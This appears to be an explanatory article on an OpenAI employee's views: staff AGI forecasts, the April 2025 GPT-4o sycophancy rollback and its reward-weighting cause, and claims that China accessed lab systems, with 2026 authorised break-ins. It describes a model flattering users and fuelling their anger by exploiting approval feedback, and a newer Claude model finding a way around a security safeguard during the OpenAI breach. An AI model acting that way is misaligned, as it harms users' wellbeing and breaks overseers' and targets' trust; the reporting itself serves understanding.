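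The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But the staff reported much larger time savings from using AI. Among them, 59% said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who used it at work. PyTorchKR reports that beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap in implied growth.

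The staff are probably both better informed and more excited. They use strong models all day and may know about unreleased ones. But much of their work is programming, which suits AI unusually well because a computer can run and test the code. A nurse would be wrong to expect the same savings. People who think AI will change everything are also more likely to apply to Anthropic.

The methods differed slightly too. Americans could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did on each question, while employees could only skip a question. The researchers left out the "don't know" answers. This could shift the figures by some points, but it can't explain a gap between 39% and 91%. American opinion may also be moving. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

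DePue suggested asking when AI would do people's work, but the researchers asked how much of it AI could do by a fixed year. A single survey round also can't show whether employees change their minds as new models arrive, which may be the most useful thing to learn from them.

In January 2025 critics accused OpenAI's staff of feeding hype about AI. Nearly all of Anthropic's employees expected extraordinary progress within about four years when asked in an internal poll, where they had less reason to perform than on X. If OpenAI's staff share that view, most of their excited posts are probably sincere. That answers the charge of dishonesty but only part of the complaint, because a sincere hint with no date or evidence can mislead readers as badly as a cynical one.

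Optimists can also point to their record. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored past forecasts about AI and found that most had underestimated the speed of progress. Even people inside the labs can guess too low. Depue admitted in the April 2025 interview that OpenAI had underestimated demand for its image generator and set aside too few chips.

This is a good reason not to dismiss fast forecasts out of hand. It does not show that the remaining ones will come true, since nobody can score a prediction about 2030 yet, and forecasters who were too cautious about test results may still be too bold about AGI. It also does little to support DePue's best-known statement on the subject, because no event could show that the chance he saw in 2025 was smaller than "very small, but significant". People will at least be able to compare the staff's 91%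 with what AI has discovered by 2030, even if they argue about what counts as Nobel-level.

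## What has he said about safety and security inside AI labs?

DePue worked on ChatGPT's tendency to flatter its users, so he knows more about how it arose than about when AGI will arrive. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the new version within days because it praised people and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a brief mistake could reach many of them.

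The model complimented users excessively and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this more serious behaviour could affect users' mental health. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which followed a New York Times article about people who had spiralled after talking to a chatbot, describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of their human judges instead of giving better answers.

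### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI first explained the failure on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a blog note with the same title, Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had published anything about the matter on its news site. Three days after the first account, OpenAI gave a much fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

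During post-training, OpenAI scores GPT-4o's answers with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. That feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them.

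A simplified version with two signals shows how this can go wrong:

score = (1 − w) × Q + w × U

Q is the rating from the main reward signal, U is the user's approval, and w is the weight given to approval, with the rest going to Q. Suppose an honest answer gets 1.0 for Q and 0.6 for U, while a flattering one gets 0.8 and 0.9. At w = 0.25, the honest answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.825. At w = 0.45, the honest answer scores 0.82 and the flattering one 0.845. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.4. Because training repeats the comparison many times, even a small difference in score can turn flattery from an occasional habit into the model's usual behavior.

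The example also shows why testing each change separately may not help. If two changes each add 0.1 to a starting weight of 0.25, the honest answer still wins with either change alone but loses with both. OpenAI thought something like this had happened when it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

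OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison that removed the changes one at a time. Its two accounts also don't fully match. In April it described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in May it presented a signal based on them as new. Perhaps it had used the ratings less directly before.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the update while others kept the old version. But the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much people used the model. These are close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to improve, so it could pass by flattering users. An independent check would have had to measure something else, such as whether the model still told users when they were wrong.

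OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call" and promised that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block future launches, even when the metrics looked good.

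### DePue's part in the response

DePue says he led the sycophancy response work. He gives no date, but he presumably means the response to this episode. OpenAI's accounts name no individuals, so they neither confirm nor contradict him. He also says he helped train "a few 4o mainlines". OpenAI uses "mainline" for its regular updates to the models in ChatGPT, and by May 2025 it had released five major ones for GPT-4o. He may therefore have worked on the faulty update as well as the repair, but he doesn't say which mainlines he helped train.

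His most interesting remark is that research that was "completely exploratory" became very useful in practice and changed the scientific understanding of the problem. In its May account, OpenAI mentions research on related issues, such as models mirroring their users and people relying on them emotionally, that had not yet become part of the launch process. If DePue means this work, OpenAI already had some of the right tools when it released the update but had not used them in making that decision. He could equally mean something else, since he doesn't describe the method or the result.

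When Depue lists the qualities his team had to balance in GPT-5, he puts sycophancy under safety and says users "unfortunately" love it. So at least one person doing this work did not treat popularity as proof that the model was behaving well.

That is good evidence of commercial pressure, because a company that depends on people choosing its product has a reason to give them what they like. It isn't evidence that anybody at OpenAI intended to make ChatGPT flattering, since a charity that trained a model on the same feedback buttons could have made the same mistake. OpenAI also withdrew a model that its test users had preferred, which a company interested only in approval might not have done. But by then the complaints were bad publicity, and OpenAI could also have lost users by keeping the model. It is more damaging that OpenAI followed its user data when the data conflicted with its testers'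 judgment.

### The claim that China has "full access"

On 19 June 2026, Depue posted that China had "full access" to the GitHub, Slack and documents of both OpenAI and Anthropic. This was a much larger claim, about a subject he knew less well. The companies keep code on GitHub and hold internal conversations on Slack, so anyone who could read all of it would know a great deal about how they build their models.

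The post claimed that spies work inside the labs, that China has complete access, and that stolen methods are turning up in Chinese open models, which anyone can download. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Depue qualified his position later in the thread, so the opening post is not a full statement of his view. Those who replied included Teortaxes, elie, roon and Miles Brundage, who all post about AI.

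He said he was relying on talks with security researchers and on his own view of OpenAI's security. He has some experience spotting weak systems. He built DeepResearch, his analytics service, on what he calls Discord's "shockingly relaxed" interface, and as a student he found a widely used detector of copied code so easy to beat that he worried about publishing the method. His early work at OpenAI also included defences against prompt injection. But an employee can notice weak security without knowing who has exploited it. He also lists no job at Anthropic, so he was depending on other people for that half of the claim.

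### What the break-ins of 2026 add

Part of the claim soon looked more plausible, when three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security company, used Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), they combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with another in the company's sign-on system to take over the accounts of employees who used the forum. Those accounts could be connected to GitHub, Slack and Outlook, a list similar to Depue's.

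The researchers proved they had access by using an employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's private code. They stopped there, without reading the code, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, Deutscher (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the code contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", and says OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it.

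Deutscher dates the break-in to 23 and 24 June, while The Express Tribune says it began on 23 July. Both dates are after Depue's post, so he cannot have been referring to the break-in. But the flaw in the forum software was older. Its developers had fixed it about a year earlier, but the company behind the forum had not adopted the fix. At least half of the route may therefore have been open when he posted, and a state intelligence service has far more people and money than Hacktron.

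AI also made the attack easier. An older Claude model helped the researchers write a version of the attack that worked on their own copy of the forum but was blocked by a safeguard on OpenAI's. A newer model, released the next day, quickly found a way around the safeguard. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* treated the episode as a sign of how vulnerable the leading labs are, which seems fair. The episode is evidence of a weakness, but it does not show that China exploited that weakness.

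In October, the start-up Cathedral, founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems under the company's programme for reporting security flaws. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through ordinary business software from outside suppliers. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

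This case is evidence both for and against "full access". Anthropic says that Cathedral reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and never got to source code or model weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Washington Post's coverage, adds that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to outside suppliers. So an intruder could read some of Anthropic's Slack without reaching its code.

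Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Anthropic would like the damage to look small. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

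Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. This is mildly reassuring, but the monitoring may have missed the rest of the activity, and a spy would try harder to stay hidden than a start-up that planned to publish a report.

### Spies, complete access and stolen methods

"Some access at some point" is far more likely than "full access". If each serious attempt to break into a lab had a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Full access would mean reading GitHub, Slack and documents at two companies, six collections in all, and staying inside long enough to follow them. If the chance were 70% for each collection and the six were independent, the chance of having all of them would be only about 12%. They aren't independent,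 since Hacktron showed that one account can open several systems, so the true figure would be higher. All these inputs are invented, but they illustrate why evidence of a single break-in is only weak evidence of full access.

There is little doubt that China is interested in hacking. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool to attack roughly 30 organisations. Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports an earlier theft from OpenAI, but doesn't establish that China was responsible. It also quotes a warning that more sophisticated attackers could leave hidden ways back into an AI company. Depue's claim would require that kind of lasting access.

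The 2026 break-ins are almost no evidence about spies, because both groups came from outside and neither needed an employee's help. Easy remote access would, if anything, reduce the need to place someone inside. The lack of a public case at either company is also only weak evidence that there are no spies, since a careful spy would look like any other member of staff. Depue's talks with security researchers may have given him better reasons for his view, but readers would need a name, a prosecution or an official finding to check them.

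Stolen methods should be easier to detect because they would leave traces in finished models, though similar traces could have other causes. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation needs only access to the product, and it can make a Chinese model reason or write like an American one even if nobody has stolen a document. Chinese researchers can also read published papers or have the same idea independently.

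Stronger evidence would be a Chinese model built with an unusual, unpublished technique that matched an American lab's internal notes in detail. Thieves could learn such a technique without taking the weights, and even a few Slack messages about which experiments worked could save a competitor months. Anthropic's assurance that its weights were safe therefore addresses only part of the worry. For now, Depue's claim is best treated as an informed suspicion. Determined states have quite likely got into some of these systems at some time, but the public evidence does not show that China has all of them.

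### Departures and catastrophic risk

DePue was working on Sora in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, left the company. Zvi's *OpenAI: Exodus* covers those departures and the discovery that OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it, which they were forbidden to reveal. Altman partly acknowledged the problem and promised to fix it. Under terms like those, a polite farewell was weak evidence of what someone thought. DePue left two years later, and his notice mentions neither his exit terms nor safety, so the fact that he stated no grievance should not count as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety work.

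DePue's prominent remarks on safety concern near-term problems, namely models that flatter people and companies that cannot keep secrets. None of his best-known posts discusses catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill enormous numbers of people or escape human control, though he may well have a view on it. When he announced a team to pursue ASI, he called its work "incredibly high-risk", but he almost certainly meant that it would probably fail. He did not say in the announcement what would happen if it succeeded.
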